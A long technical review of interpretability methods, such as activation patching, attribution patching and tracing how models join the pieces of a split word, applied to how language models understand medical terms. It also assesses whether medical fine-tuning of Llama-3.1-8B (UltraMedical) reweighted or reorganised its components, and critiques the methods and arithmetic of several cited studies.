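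Every such map of the residual stream starts at the term and ends at the last position, whatever the model knows. The two prompts differ only in the class name, so copying the starting vectors of all its tokens turns one prompt into the other, and recovery is 1. Copying the vector at the last position after the last layer also gives 1, because the logits depend only on that vector. The informative part of the map is between these two points, where one can learn at which layers the information moves and which components move it. To find the components, one copies the output of a head or an MLP block instead of the whole vector.

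Because the later layers run normally, recovery includes the indirect effects that component accuracy misses. Recovery shows that an activation is enough to shift the answer. Copying the activation in the other direction, from the changed run into the clean one, tests whether it is also necessary.

### Noise or a matched term

Meng, Bau and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing in 2022, spoiled the prompt in another way. They added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, such as the name of a person, and then restored clean activations one at a time. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeat the procedure with noise at three times the standard deviation of the subjects' starting vectors. They measure

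indirect effect = P(right word, with one activation restored) − P(right word, with nothing restored)

where both probabilities come from the noisy prompt.

Noise works on any term and doesn't require a matched one, but the noisy vectors are unlike any that occurred in training. Khwaja and colleagues avoid noise for this reason, citing *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). A matched term is ordinary input, but it must have the same number of tokens as the original, and the comparison can only reveal what differs between the two terms. Patching between *vasoconstrictor* and *bronchoconstrictor* can't show where the model represents constriction, because both runs contain it.

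JU's wrong options define other real terms, which could serve as partners for the original term. Replacing the term with the one that option C defines, for example, should change the right answer to C. Many items would be unusable because the token counts differ or the passage no longer makes sense. For *tears*, it would be better to keep the word and change the passage from a torn muscle to someone crying. Recovery at the word itself would then show by which layer the model has resolved the word to its clinical sense.

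### Estimating patches from gradients

A JU prompt of 200 tokens would need 1,056 × 200 = 211,200 patched runs to cover every component at every position. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate:

estimated change in lead = (clean activation − changed activation) · slope of the lead

The slope is the gradient in the changed run, and one backward pass through the network gives it for all activations together.

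*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same idea to edges, the connections between an earlier component and a later one that reads its output:

edge score = (earlier component's clean output − its changed output) · slope of the lead with respect to the later component's input

Llama-3.1-8B has over 540,000 such pairs of components, and edge attribution patching scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass. On JU it could list the components that feed L17H24, the head that probably selects the answer.

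Like other gradient estimates, this one assumes a constant slope. Suppose L17H24 attends almost entirely to option B in the changed run. A tiny change to its input hardly moves its attention, so the slope is close to zero and the method would miss an important connection, even though copying in the whole clean activation would redirect the head to A. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers a second-order correction, which also accounts for changes in the slope. Without such a correction, it is safer to use the gradient scores as a filter and then test the top candidates with actual patching.

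### Joining the pieces of a term

The first step in tracing *hydromyelia* is to find how information from "hydro" and "my" reaches the last piece, "elia". Busigin and Pinter found that Llama2-7B starts joining pieces in layer 1 (counting from zero). They used pairs of artificially split words that share a piece. When they split *poor* into "po" and "or", the vector at "or" ends up close to the vector for the unsplit word, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. When they split *error* into "err" and "or", the similarity is only 0.48. Since both words end in "or", any difference at that position must have come from the first piece through attention.

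For pairs like this, copying the output of layer 1's attention from the successful word into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them. Three of the layer's 32 heads accounted for most of this effect. For pairs that share their first piece, such as *folder* and *food*, the same patch closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the layer's MLP block closed 53%. The paper therefore attributes the carrying to attention and the combining to the MLP block. Attention does much less in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the equivalent patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

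Longer words take a few more layers. The last position held enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Each middle piece passes information along about one layer after the piece before it. Three-piece words that differed in the first piece took until layer 5, which is a reasonable guess for *hydromyelia*. The pieces had the same roles in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. The models with rotary position encoding, which Llama 3.1 also uses, needed one to five layers for two-piece words.

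It is still only a guess, because the method excludes terms that the tokenizer always splits, and these may be the terms for which joining the pieces fails most often. Where a word is split matters even when the word is common. When *advanced* is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama2-7B continues with words like "technology", but when it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft", as if "d" were the start of a new word.

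*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) provides a different kind of evidence, which does apply to naturally split words. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, information about the preceding tokens fades in the early layers, as though the model had replaced the pieces with a single unit. Kaplan and colleagues note that this fading doesn't occur at single-token words. The paper's list of sequences with this footprint includes *reticulum* and *hydroxyl*, but also code fragments ending in "INSERT INTO". The footprint may therefore be evidence that a sequence is familiar to the model, but not that the model knows what it means.

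A model may also do without an entry for the whole term. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented drugs such as *dimicillin* from a meaningless stem and a real ending, and found that models often treat them as real members of the class, here antibiotics. To see how much this matters for 653 real drugs, they replaced the stem, the ending or both with nonsense and computed

affix score = (P with real ending only − P with neither) / (P with real name − P with neither)

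averaged over ten sets of nonsense variants, where P is the probability of the right definition among four options. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ending was the main source for 206 drugs and the full name for 157. For 250 others, the real name did not reliably beat nonsense. Activation patching placed the effect of the ending in the early to middle layers.

The wrong definitions in that test came from unrelated drugs, so knowing a drug's class was enough to pick the right one. JU's near misses require more specific knowledge, but many medical terms are built from regular parts. In *hydromyelia*, *hydro-* refers to water and *myel-* to the spinal cord. A patch at "elia" that restores the right answer could be transferring a stored association for the whole word or a meaning the model has worked out from its parts. Running the same trace on invented terms with real roots would help distinguish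 these two explanations.

### Adding attributes and fetching the right one

Tracing by Meng et al. (2022) pointed to MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, and Geva et al. (2023) found evidence for the sequence of steps that is now the standard account. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates it with "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP blocks there combine the two names and add what the model associates with the person, including basketball. Another head then carries basketball to "plays", where the model uses it to predict the next token.

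Newer work mostly confirms the outline. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLP blocks, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention.

Choe and colleagues found an exception when they traced facts in 17 models, using 100 prompts that each model answered correctly. Restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect in the GPT and Llama models, but restoring early attention outputs had a larger effect in the Qwen models. They conclude that Qwen stores facts in attention, which seems to go too far. Their follow-up tests gave conflicting results. Corrupting the early attention outputs while the rest of the state stayed restored made little difference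 in Qwen, and only setting five consecutive layers of attention to zero had a clear effect. Early attention also joins the pieces of a name, so without it the model might fail to recall facts because it no longer has the name. The diffusion study also included Qwen and found that early attention contributed less than the MLP blocks.

Khwaja and colleagues' result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more directly relevant to medical terms. Patching the residual stream at the tokens of the drug class changed the answer only in roughly the first ten layers, presumably because later positions already have the relevant information by then. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, showed the same pattern. Patching a single MLP block did very little, so Khwaja and colleagues patched windows of about ten layers. The largest average recovery was 0.76 at the tokens of the class and 0.80 at the last token of the prompt.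 Windows that wide can't show which blocks matter within the first ten layers.

They also report that the middle tokens of the class name had much larger effects than its last token, contrary to the standard account. The choice of class pairs may explain part of this. *Vasoconstrictor agents* and *bronchoconstrictor agents* end in the same word, so the last token starts out identical in both runs and differs only after attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Noise would have corrupted the last token along with the others. Pairs of classes with different endings would make a fairer test.

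Their probes raise a similar problem. A probe on the summed vectors of a class name could perfectly distinguish central nervous system stimulants from depressants, even before the first layer, and Khwaja and colleagues take this to mean that the starting vectors already encode pharmacology. But a Llama token has the same starting vector wherever it appears, so before the first layer each class name always has the same sum. The probe only had to separate two fixed sums, which it could have done for any two phrases.

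The layer at which information leaves the term seems to depend on the task. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced 194 facts in a masked model and found that restoring the subject's vectors recovered most of the answer up to about layer 24, and that the effect moved to the answer position between layers 25 and 28. In a fill-in-the-blank prompt, the model has no use for the attribute before the blank, whereas in Khwaja and colleagues' questions the options follow the class name, so the model can start comparing them with the class as soon as it has formed a meaning for the name.

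The relevant layers may also depend on the subject of the question. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) asked models where in the cell a protein is found, once with the gene's symbol and once with a database number for the protein. It then copied the vector at the last position of the gene-symbol prompt into the database-number prompt. This worked at substantially later layers than in the paper's chemistry questions.

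### Maps of medical knowledge in five larger models

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, made the broadest attempt to say at what depth medical knowledge lies. They studied Llama3.3-70B, Gemma3-27B, its medical version MedGemma-27B, Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. For each of several topics, including symptoms, diseases and drugs, they applied four techniques to whole layers:

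- Clustering. They ran prompts such as "A patient has headache", compressed the activations of each layer with a method called UMAP, and measured whether prompts with the same medical label lay close together.
- Saliency. They computed how steeply the loss on an expected answer responds to each layer's weights.
- Lesioning. They skipped one layer at a time, and GPT-4o graded the damage to the model's written answer from 1 (none) to 10 (gibberish).
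- Activation patching. They copied the attention and MLP outputs of one layer between prompts such as "For migraine, a common symptom is" and the same prompt about epilepsy, and measured recovery.

For clustering they used the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

s = (b − a) / (larger of a and b)

Here a is a prompt's average distance to prompts with the same label, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 when groups are tight and separate, about 0 when they overlap, and negative when prompts are closer to another group than to their own. The table gives the highest average score in any layer, with the layer in brackets.

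| Model (layers) | Symptoms | Diseases | Drugs by mechanism | Drugs by specialty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B (80) | 0.19 (63) | 0.16 (58) | 0.07 (75) | 0.19 (78) |
| Gemma3-27B (62) | −0.10 (12) | −0.01 (61) | 0.03 (45) | 0.05 (44) |
| MedGemma-27B (62) | −0.08 (12) | −0.03 (61) | −0.01 (44) | 0.01 (45) |
| Qwen-32B (64) | 0.24 (56) | 0.21 (60) | 0.03 (62) | 0.06 (58) |
| GPT-OSS-120B (36) | 0.23 (31) | 0.10 (32) | 0.07 (30) | 0.07 (33) |

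None of these groups is well separated. Marinescu and colleagues report that drugs cluster more by medical specialty than by mechanism of action in most of the models, but even in Llama, where the difference is largest, the margins of error overlap (0.19 ± 0.13 against 0.07 ± 0.08). The scores for the two Gemma models are low partly because their activations collapse into a few clumps in the middle layers.

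Marinescu and colleagues then combined the results of the four techniques into a map for each model. The map for Llama3.3-70B places symptoms in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, diseases in layers 0 to 5 and possibly 27 to 37, and drugs in layers 15 to 45. It also places a patient's age in layers 0 to 5 and, less certainly, drug dosage in layers 0 to 40. From this they conclude that Llama processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers, but most of the analyses of Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B pointed to the second half.

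The Llama map marks the layers where the clustering score rises fastest, while the table shows where the score is highest, in layers 58 to 78. This is why the two seem to conflict. Marking the fastest rise is defensible if the aim is to find where the model does the computation, since a layer can keep a high score just by passing on what earlier layers computed. Neither the map nor the table shows where the weights store an association.

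The other three techniques mark the layers that score above the 75th percentile. Some layers always pass this threshold, even if every layer contributes almost equally, so an interval on the map is weak evidence by itself. Agreement between techniques is better evidence, and Marinescu and colleagues rely on it. However, saliency and patching identified different layers within the first half for drug dosage.

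Some of the patching scores also look unstable. Recovery should normally lie between 0 and 1, but for drug dosage it averaged 2.20 over Llama's layers, and Qwen's best layer scored 7.33 with a margin of ±12.29. This can happen when the clean and changed leads are almost equal. If the clean lead is 1.0 and the changed lead is 0.9, a patch that raises the changed lead to 1.2 has a recovery of 3, although it moved the lead by only 0.3. Leaving out pairs whose clean and changed leads are close would prevent this.

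### A small model tuned on epilepsy abstracts

Bahador (2025), in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, trained GPT-2 further on 9,958 abstracts about epilepsy and related topics. The paper concludes that the definition of a term lies in the final output layer, while associations between terms are spread over several layers. The experiments don't support this difference, which would be important if it held.

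One question was what "IEDs" are (interictal epileptiform discharges, abnormal electrical activity between seizures). The clean run contained the question and the right answer, and the changed run replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Bahador compared the two answers by the average logits of their words, measured at the end of the prompt. Copying the final layer's output from the clean run into the changed run raised the right answer's lead from 0.97 to 2.19, its full value in the clean run. This necessarily happens because the logits are computed from that output. The same patch would restore 100% of the lead for any question, including one about a subject the model has learned nothing about.

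The other two results concern a question about what these discharges are associated with, and there the arithmetic is wrong. For the first feed-forward layer, the leads were 0.76 (clean), −0.34 (changed) and 0.43 (patched). Bahador reports a recovery of 56%, but the formula gives

(0.43 + 0.34) / (0.76 + 0.34) = 0.70

For what the paper calls a convolutional layer, the leads were 0.126, −1.463 and −0.090. The reported 13.6% is the share of the gap that remained after the patch, so recovery was 86.4%. The paper concludes from the low figure that low-level features contribute little to reasoning, but this conclusion does not hold with the corrected figure. The paper also misdescribes the layer. "Conv1D" is the name a popular software version of GPT-2 gives to its ordinary weight matrices, and the dimensions listed match the first matrix of an MLP block.

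A more basic problem with the design is that each result comes from a single question, and the prompt already includes an answer. A model that tends to repeat recent words would favour the right answer in the clean run without any knowledge of epilepsy. A test of parametric knowledge should use two prompts that differ in the term and omit the answer, as Khwaja and colleagues' prompts do.

### Early layers for the meaning, late layers for the letter

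Marinescu and colleagues place most medical knowledge in the first half of Llama3.3-70B, while the strong JU components in Llama-3.1-8B lie in layers 17 to 31 of 32. These findings are compatible because a layer that forms a term's meaning can be essential even if its component accuracy is at chance. The interval for drugs in the larger model, layers 15 to 45 of 80, would correspond to about layers 6 to 18 in a 32-layer network. L17H24 would then select an answer near the end of the layers that form the term's meaning.

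That conversion assumes that models of different sizes divide their depth in the same proportions, and the results for Qwen and GPT-OSS give reason to doubt this. Khwaja and colleagues' traces are better evidence because they come from the 8B model itself and from multiple-choice questions. The name of a drug class matters at its own tokens for about ten layers, and L17H24 comes seven layers later. In between, the model probably compares the class with the options at the options' tokens. If that is right, the comparison happens in layers where neither kind of map shows much.

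Nobody seems to have traced JU like this. Each JU item has a passage, a term and five long definitions, whereas Khwaja and colleagues asked the model to choose between two compounds. Recognising a definition may require more of a term's meaning than assigning a compound to a class, and the model may need more layers to form that meaning. One could use JU's own wrong options as a source of partner terms and measure recovery layer by layer at the term, at the definitions and at the last position. If the account above is right, recovery at the term should have mostly faded before layer 17. If copying the vector at "elia" still changed the answer at layer 20, later heads would have to be reading the meaning directly from the term, and the late components on the JU map might be doing more than choosing a letter.

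## Comparing a general model with a domain-tuned one: reweighting or reorganisation

UltraMedical and Instruct have the same 1,056 components in the same arrangement, so researchers can compare them one component at a time. From this comparison, Keng and Sun concluded that medical training changed how much certain components contribute to the answer without reorganising what the model knows about terms. Reweighting means that the same components do the same work with more or less influence. Reorganisation would mean that the work had moved to other components, or that some components now computed something different. Deciding between the two requires a measurement for which they predict different results.

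### What each kind of change predicts

On JI, let c₁ be the amount by which Instruct's first component favours "jargon" over "not jargon" on a given item, c₂ the same for the second component, and so on. Together these amounts make up Instruct's lead for "jargon" on that item. If medical training only reweighted the components, a single set of multipliers should turn Instruct's contributions into UltraMedical's lead on every item:

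UltraMedical's lead ≈ b + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a₁₀₅₆c₁₀₅₆

The offset b allows for a constant push towards one answer. One would fit the multipliers on training items, using UltraMedical's leads as the target whether or not its answers are correct, and then predict its answers to new items. If the predictions are good, UltraMedical behaves like a rescaled Instruct. If tuning reorganised the components, UltraMedical should treat some terms in ways that no rescaling can reproduce, and the predictions should fail on those terms.

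The predictions need a baseline, because the models already agree on 2,425 of the 2,990 test items. Copying Instruct's answers would therefore predict UltraMedical's correctly 81% of the time. Adding only the offset might do much better, since UltraMedical chose "jargon" in 563 of the 565 disagreements. If the offset alone did as well as all the multipliers together, the test would provide no evidence that medical training had reweighted any particular component.

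Keng and Sun did not run this test. They fitted multipliers to the correct answers, separately in each model, so their results show how to improve each model but not whether one is a rescaled version of the other.

Good predictions would not prove that each component kept the same function. On JU, many components pass on the same decision, so a weighted sum of Instruct's contributions could match UltraMedical's answers even if different heads now produced that decision. Correlating each component's contributions in the two models across items would help to check this. If L17H24 had changed only in strength, its contributions in the two models would correlate almost perfectly.

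The published figures rule out the strictest version of reweighting, in which each component's contributions are only multiplied by a positive number. That wouldn't change which letter the component favours, so its component accuracy would stay the same. But on JU, L17H24 favours the right letter on 75.5% of items in Instruct and 70.9% in UltraMedical, so it must favour a different letter in the two models on at least 69 items. For L26H3, the minimum is 55 items.

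A looser version could still be true, in which training changed only how strongly each component writes to the residual stream. Later components would then receive different inputs, and the letters they favour could change too. One could test this by applying the multipliers while Instruct is running instead of in the final sum. Keng and Sun's ablation code already multiplies each component's output by 1 or 0 during the run, so the only change needed would be to allow other values. Fitting the multipliers would take longer, because every adjustment requires running the model again.

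### How similar the rankings are

Keng and Sun's main evidence is that the two models rank their components similarly by accuracy. They measure this with a weighted version of Kendall's τ (tau), which checks for every pair of components whether both models put them in the same order:

τ = (weight of pairs in the same order − weight of pairs in opposite orders) / total weight

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. In each ranking, a component in place r adds 1/r to the weight of every pair it belongs to, so pairs that include a top component count most. Keng and Sun found a τ of 0.72 on JU and 0.59 on JI. Ignoring ties, pairs in the same order in both rankings therefore made up 86% of the total weight on JU and about 80% on JI.

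JI has a τ of 0.59 even though the two models share none of their five best components. τ is less sensitive to changes at the top than its weighting suggests. A component that drops from 1st place to 41st still ranks above 1,015 others, so only 40 of its 1,055 pairs change order. The components most likely to matter can therefore differ a lot between the two models even when τ is 0.59.

Keng and Sun also give no baseline for judging whether 0.72 is high. Two identical models would score 1 on the same items, but changes unrelated to medical knowledge can also reorder components, as Chang and colleagues found when they changed the prompt template. Comparing Instruct with itself under two of Keng and Sun's prompts would show how far τ falls when the weights stay the same. If it fell to 0.6 on JI, the difference between Instruct and UltraMedical would be unremarkable.

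The comparison also needs a lower baseline, which is how similar two rankings would be if they shared only general machinery. Some agreement would arise simply because, on probably any multiple-choice test, the upper layers write the letter and the lower layers score at chance. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading overlap can be. The study fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-1B on different datasets and listed the components or connections that mattered most for each. The lists for SQuAD and CoQA, both question-answering datasets, overlapped by 31%. To the nearest per cent, the SQuAD list overlapped just as much with the list for KDE4, a translation dataset. For JU, a useful comparison would be the τ between Instruct's ranking on medical definitions and its ranking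 on everyday words such as *kettle*. If that were also about 0.7, the agreement between Instruct and UltraMedical would show only that both models answer multiple-choice questions in a similar way.

Keng and Sun's 95% intervals for τ (0.69 to 0.76 on JU and 0.47 to 0.65 on JI) don't help with either comparison, because they resampled the components but kept the test items fixed. The intervals therefore don't show how much τ would vary with a different set of terms.

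The calculation may also contain a mistake. Keng and Sun reversed the sign of the accuracies because they understood the function they used from SciPy, a software library, to rank values in ascending order. According to SciPy's documentation, the function ranks the largest values first by default. If their code matches their description, the published figures give the most weight to the *least* accurate components. Recomputing τ without the reversal would settle this.

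A more basic limitation is that the rankings use accuracy, and two components can be equally accurate without giving the same answers. One version of a head could be right on 60% of JI items and its counterpart on a different 60%, with only 20% of all items in both sets. On a yes/no test they would disagree on the other 80%, but τ would not reflect this because their accuracies are equal. The item-by-item correlation would show the disagreement, and it would need no new runs because Keng and Sun saved every component's contributions.

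### Removing one model's best components from the other

Keng and Sun also removed from each model the components that scored highest in the other. They report that accuracy followed much the same curve as when they removed each model's own highest-scoring components, which they take as further evidence against reorganisation.

On JU, the two removals may have been nearly the same experiment, because four of the five best components are the same in both models, including L17H24, by far the most damaging one to remove. The more the two lists of twenty overlap, the closer the curves have to be, whatever the components do. A sharper test would remove only the components on one model's list but not the other's. If UltraMedical had come to rely on new components, removing those should hurt it much more than it hurts Instruct.

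JI was an exception, as UltraMedical's accuracy rose notably when Keng and Sun removed Instruct's best components from it. These components may push UltraMedical too hard towards "jargon", so that removing them corrects its bias, which would fit reweighting. Or they may have come to do something unhelpful in UltraMedical, which would be reorganisation.

To distinguish these explanations, one could again check how often a jargon term gets a larger lead than a non-jargon term. Correcting a constant bias would not change this rate, whereas an increase would mean that the removed components had made the two kinds of term harder to tell apart.

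### Fitted component weights and a simpler explanation

Keng and Sun obtained their remaining evidence by fitting a multiplier for every component, using the method of Chang and colleagues. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test items.

| Model | JU: original | JU: fitted | JI: original | JI: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 76.1 | 76.9 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| UltraMedical | 74.1 | 74.2 | 53.1 | 56.1 |

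According to the abstract, reweighting closes the gap with the general-purpose model. But on JI it closes only about half the gap, leaving UltraMedical 2.7 points below the unmodified Instruct.

In both models, the JI fit reduced MLP-29 and L30H27 the most. Their multipliers fell to almost 0 in UltraMedical, and to 0.27 and 0.39 in Instruct. Two of UltraMedical's false positives were *addiction* and *tablet*, each with a lead of about 2.0 for "jargon". The fit reduced both leads to 0.0, and Keng and Sun attribute this to the loss of L30H27's contribution. They conclude that medical training had amplified certain components' bias towards "jargon".

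This is plausible, but the multipliers don't show it. They measure how much of each component the fit keeps, which depends on all the other components too. A larger average contribution from L30H27 to the lead in UltraMedical than in Instruct would be evidence of amplification. Keng and Sun could calculate these averages from their stored contributions, but they don't report them.

The fit might also have reduced the two components for a reason unrelated to jargon. It minimises a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. On JI both models are right only slightly more often than chance, so an easy way to lower the loss is to make every answer less confident by shrinking the largest contributions. UltraMedical is more overconfident than Instruct, so its large contributors should shrink more. This could explain why the same two components lost the most weight in both models, and why Instruct's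 accuracy fell. One could check this by dividing each model's leads by a constant that makes its confidence match its accuracy before fitting the multipliers.

An even simpler possibility is that UltraMedical needs a different threshold. If its lead were always Instruct's lead plus a constant, every disagreement would go in the same direction, as all but two do. Subtracting the constant would then bring UltraMedical's accuracy up to Instruct's 58.8%, which is better than the 56.1% from fitting 1,056 multipliers. The real difference is probably less regular, since UltraMedical could favour "jargon" more strongly for some terms than for others and still produce one-sided disagreements. But the fit can imitate an offset, because some components favour the same answer on every item and changing their multipliers shifts the threshold. Keng and Sun don't compare their fit with a single offset chosen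 on the training items. Without that comparison, the three-point gain isn't evidence that UltraMedical's problem lies in particular components.

The figures reported for the gain are also hard to reconcile. Keng and Sun say the fit corrected 270 false positives while adding 146 false negatives. That would be a net gain of 124 items, or 4.1 points, but the accuracies in the table imply about 90 items. They also report p = 0.01 for the gain, using a test that counts only items whose correctness changed. If only those 416 answers had changed, p would be far below 0.001. A net gain of 90 items gives p = 0.01 only if roughly 1,200 answers changed, which is 40% of the test. Either one of the figures is wrong or the fit altered UltraMedical's behaviour much more than the description suggests.

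The JU results count slightly against reweighting. If UltraMedical's contributions were rescaled copies of Instruct's, any answers obtained by choosing multipliers for one model could also be obtained from the other. With enough training items, the two fitted models should then perform about equally well. The gap between them should therefore have shrunk, but it grew from 2.0 points to 2.7. This evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap, and because the method penalises large multipliers and may stop before finding the best ones.

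### Before and after, or two siblings

Keng and Sun write as though UltraMedical is the result of further training on Instruct, but they don't document which model it started from. Its developers may instead have started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had trained on text but not yet to follow instructions. Instruct and UltraMedical would then have been trained separately from the same base model.

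If UltraMedical was trained from the base model rather than from Instruct, lower accuracy for L17H24 in UltraMedical than in Instruct would have two possible explanations. Medical training may have made the head worse, or Meta's instruction training, which UltraMedical would not have had, may have made it better. A τ of 0.72 between the two models would then suggest that both kinds of training preserved much of the base model's ranking, not that medical training preserved Instruct's. Testing the base model on JU and JI with the same prompts would make it possible to measure how far each of the other two had moved from it. Comparing the weights could show which model UltraMedical descends from.

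Even if Instruct is the parent, UltraMedical's developers chose both its training text and its training method, and either could explain a difference between the two models. Keng and Sun acknowledge this. They tried to train their own medical version under controlled conditions, but the results weren't reliable enough to use.

### The same heads with some extra help

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F", and ended with "Box F contains the". The model had to name the object. Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved performance on this task considerably, although the arithmetic did not involve boxes.

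To find the heads responsible in Llama-7B, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They found 72 heads in four groups. The last group attends to the right object and copies it, and the earlier groups mostly find that object's position in the list and pass it on. They then tested the same 72 heads in each model by replacing every other head's output with its average. Accuracy is in per cent, and guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

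| Model | Further training | Whole model | Same 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero, so the original 72 remained important after training. In Goat, these heads alone scored higher than the whole of Llama-7B, but they account for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The additional heads performed the same kinds of functions as the original ones.

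Prakash and colleagues describe this as enhancement of an existing mechanism. That fairly describes the method the models use, but the change isn't pure reweighting, because more than a hundred extra heads became involved. The same distinction could matter for UltraMedical. Its old components could stay near the top of the ranking while new ones took over part of the computation, and τ would hardly change.

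They also copied the outputs of selected heads from the tuned models into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the tuned models. This doesn't show that the improvement happened in those heads, since they write the answer and their outputs already reflect any improvement in earlier steps. But Llama-7B could use vectors from a model with different weights, so the two models must represent the information in much the same way.

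The same experiment would be a good test for JU. It would run both models on each item and copy L17H24's output from UltraMedical into Instruct. If Instruct's answers then followed UltraMedical's on items where the two heads select different options, the head's output would carry the selection in a form both models can use. Copying only the attention pattern would show whether the heads differ in which option they select or in what they write after selecting one.

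Prakash and colleagues' results don't carry over directly to medical terms. The boxes task tests whether a model can use information in the prompt, so it needs no stored facts. They also left all the MLP blocks in place, so they couldn't tell whether training had changed the role of any particular block. If MLP blocks supply much of a term's meaning, a comparison limited to attention heads could miss an important change in those blocks.

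### An old ability under a thin new layer

Training can also leave an ability intact while changing what the model does with it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small transformers whose abilities they could control. They built some by translating a program directly into weights and trained others on strings generated by artificial grammars.

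In one task, a model could already count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and further training taught it to count a different one. Suppose the old letter is *a*, the new one is *b*, and every training string contains exactly three more *b*s than *a*s. The model doesn't need to learn to count *b*s. It can count *a*s as before and add 3:

new answer = g(old answer)

Jain and colleagues call the added step g a wrapper. They found that when the model already had a relevant ability, further training usually produced a wrapper, often confined to a few weights or neurons. Removing those weights or neurons brought the old behaviour back, as did a few steps of further training on the original task. They report similar results for a language model trained on simple children's stories.

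UltraMedical's tendency to call terms jargon could be a wrapper of this kind, in which the model judges a term much as Instruct does and then shifts its answer towards "jargon". One could test this by training UltraMedical briefly on a few JI items, with equal numbers of both answers, and measuring how quickly it recovers Instruct's accuracy. A fast recovery would suggest that UltraMedical had kept the ability to distinguish the terms, provided that a model without that ability learned more slowly from the same items.

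A wrapper doesn't fit neatly into either category. The old components do the same work as before, but g is new, and adding 3 to a count isn't the same as giving the count more influence. If every test string has three extra *b*s, a model that adds 3 gives the same answers as one that counts *b*s, so telling them apart requires strings that break the pattern. The equivalent test for UltraMedical would use everyday words in clinical notes and medical terms in ordinary prose, because medical training may have taught it to treat a clinical setting as a sign of jargon. Keng and Sun suspect this from its errors, but all of JI's passages come from clinical notes, so JI can't test the model on medical terms in ordinary prose.

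Results from models this simple don't show how often wrappers occur in a model with eight billion weights. Jain and colleagues knew which abilities their models had before fine-tuning, but nobody has a complete list of Llama's abilities.

### Same components, different connections

A list of components can stay the same while the connections between them change. According to Li and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) followed models through further training on mathematical tasks and found that the main change was in the connections, while comparatively few components joined or left.

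This result conflicts less with Prakash and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because they tested whether the same heads were sufficient and did similar work, and heads can meet both conditions while drawing on different sources. The tasks also differ. But the result is a problem for Keng and Sun's argument, because component accuracy depends only on what a component writes at the end of the prompt. If L17H24 took its information from one set of earlier heads in Instruct and another in UltraMedical, it could still favour the right letter about equally often in both. One would therefore expect a high τ from the same components whether or not the connections among them had changed. Keng and Sun accept in a footnote that reorganisation through such indirect pathways is possible.

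One could look for it by running edge attribution patching on both models for JU, comparing the connections into L17H24, and confirming any differences with actual patching.

### Large changes and important components

It may be tempting to look for a reorganisation wherever training has changed a model the most. Li and colleagues give a reason not to. They trained GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for classifying sentiment, answering questions and translating. For every head, they measured how far training had moved its attention:

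change = average of KL(attention before ‖ attention after)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero if they are the same. Li and colleagues averaged it over all positions in the test texts, then over the heads in each layer. To find the layers that mattered for a task, they applied edge attribution patching to the trained model and kept the 400 highest-scoring connections.

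The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers whose attention had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the relationship between a layer's importance and its change in attention as weak, but give no correlation coefficient. A separate comparison of each layer's vectors before and after training showed the largest differences in roughly the last tenth of the network.

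Replacing what the 400 connections carried with values from a corrupted prompt lowered performance by 79% to 86%, which supports the claim that they matter. But doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44% to 67%, a much larger drop than one would expect given that Llama-2-7B has over half a million connections between components. The intervention itself may have caused some of the damage, which would make it hard to judge how much more important the original 400 are. Averaging over heads could also hide a large change in a single important head such as L17H24.

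Li and colleagues scored importance only after training, so they can't tell whether the same components were important before it. Their results therefore don't favour either reweighting or reorganisation. They do suggest that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. A medical model's last layers could change a great deal without affecting how it understands *hydromyelia*, and a small change elsewhere could matter more.

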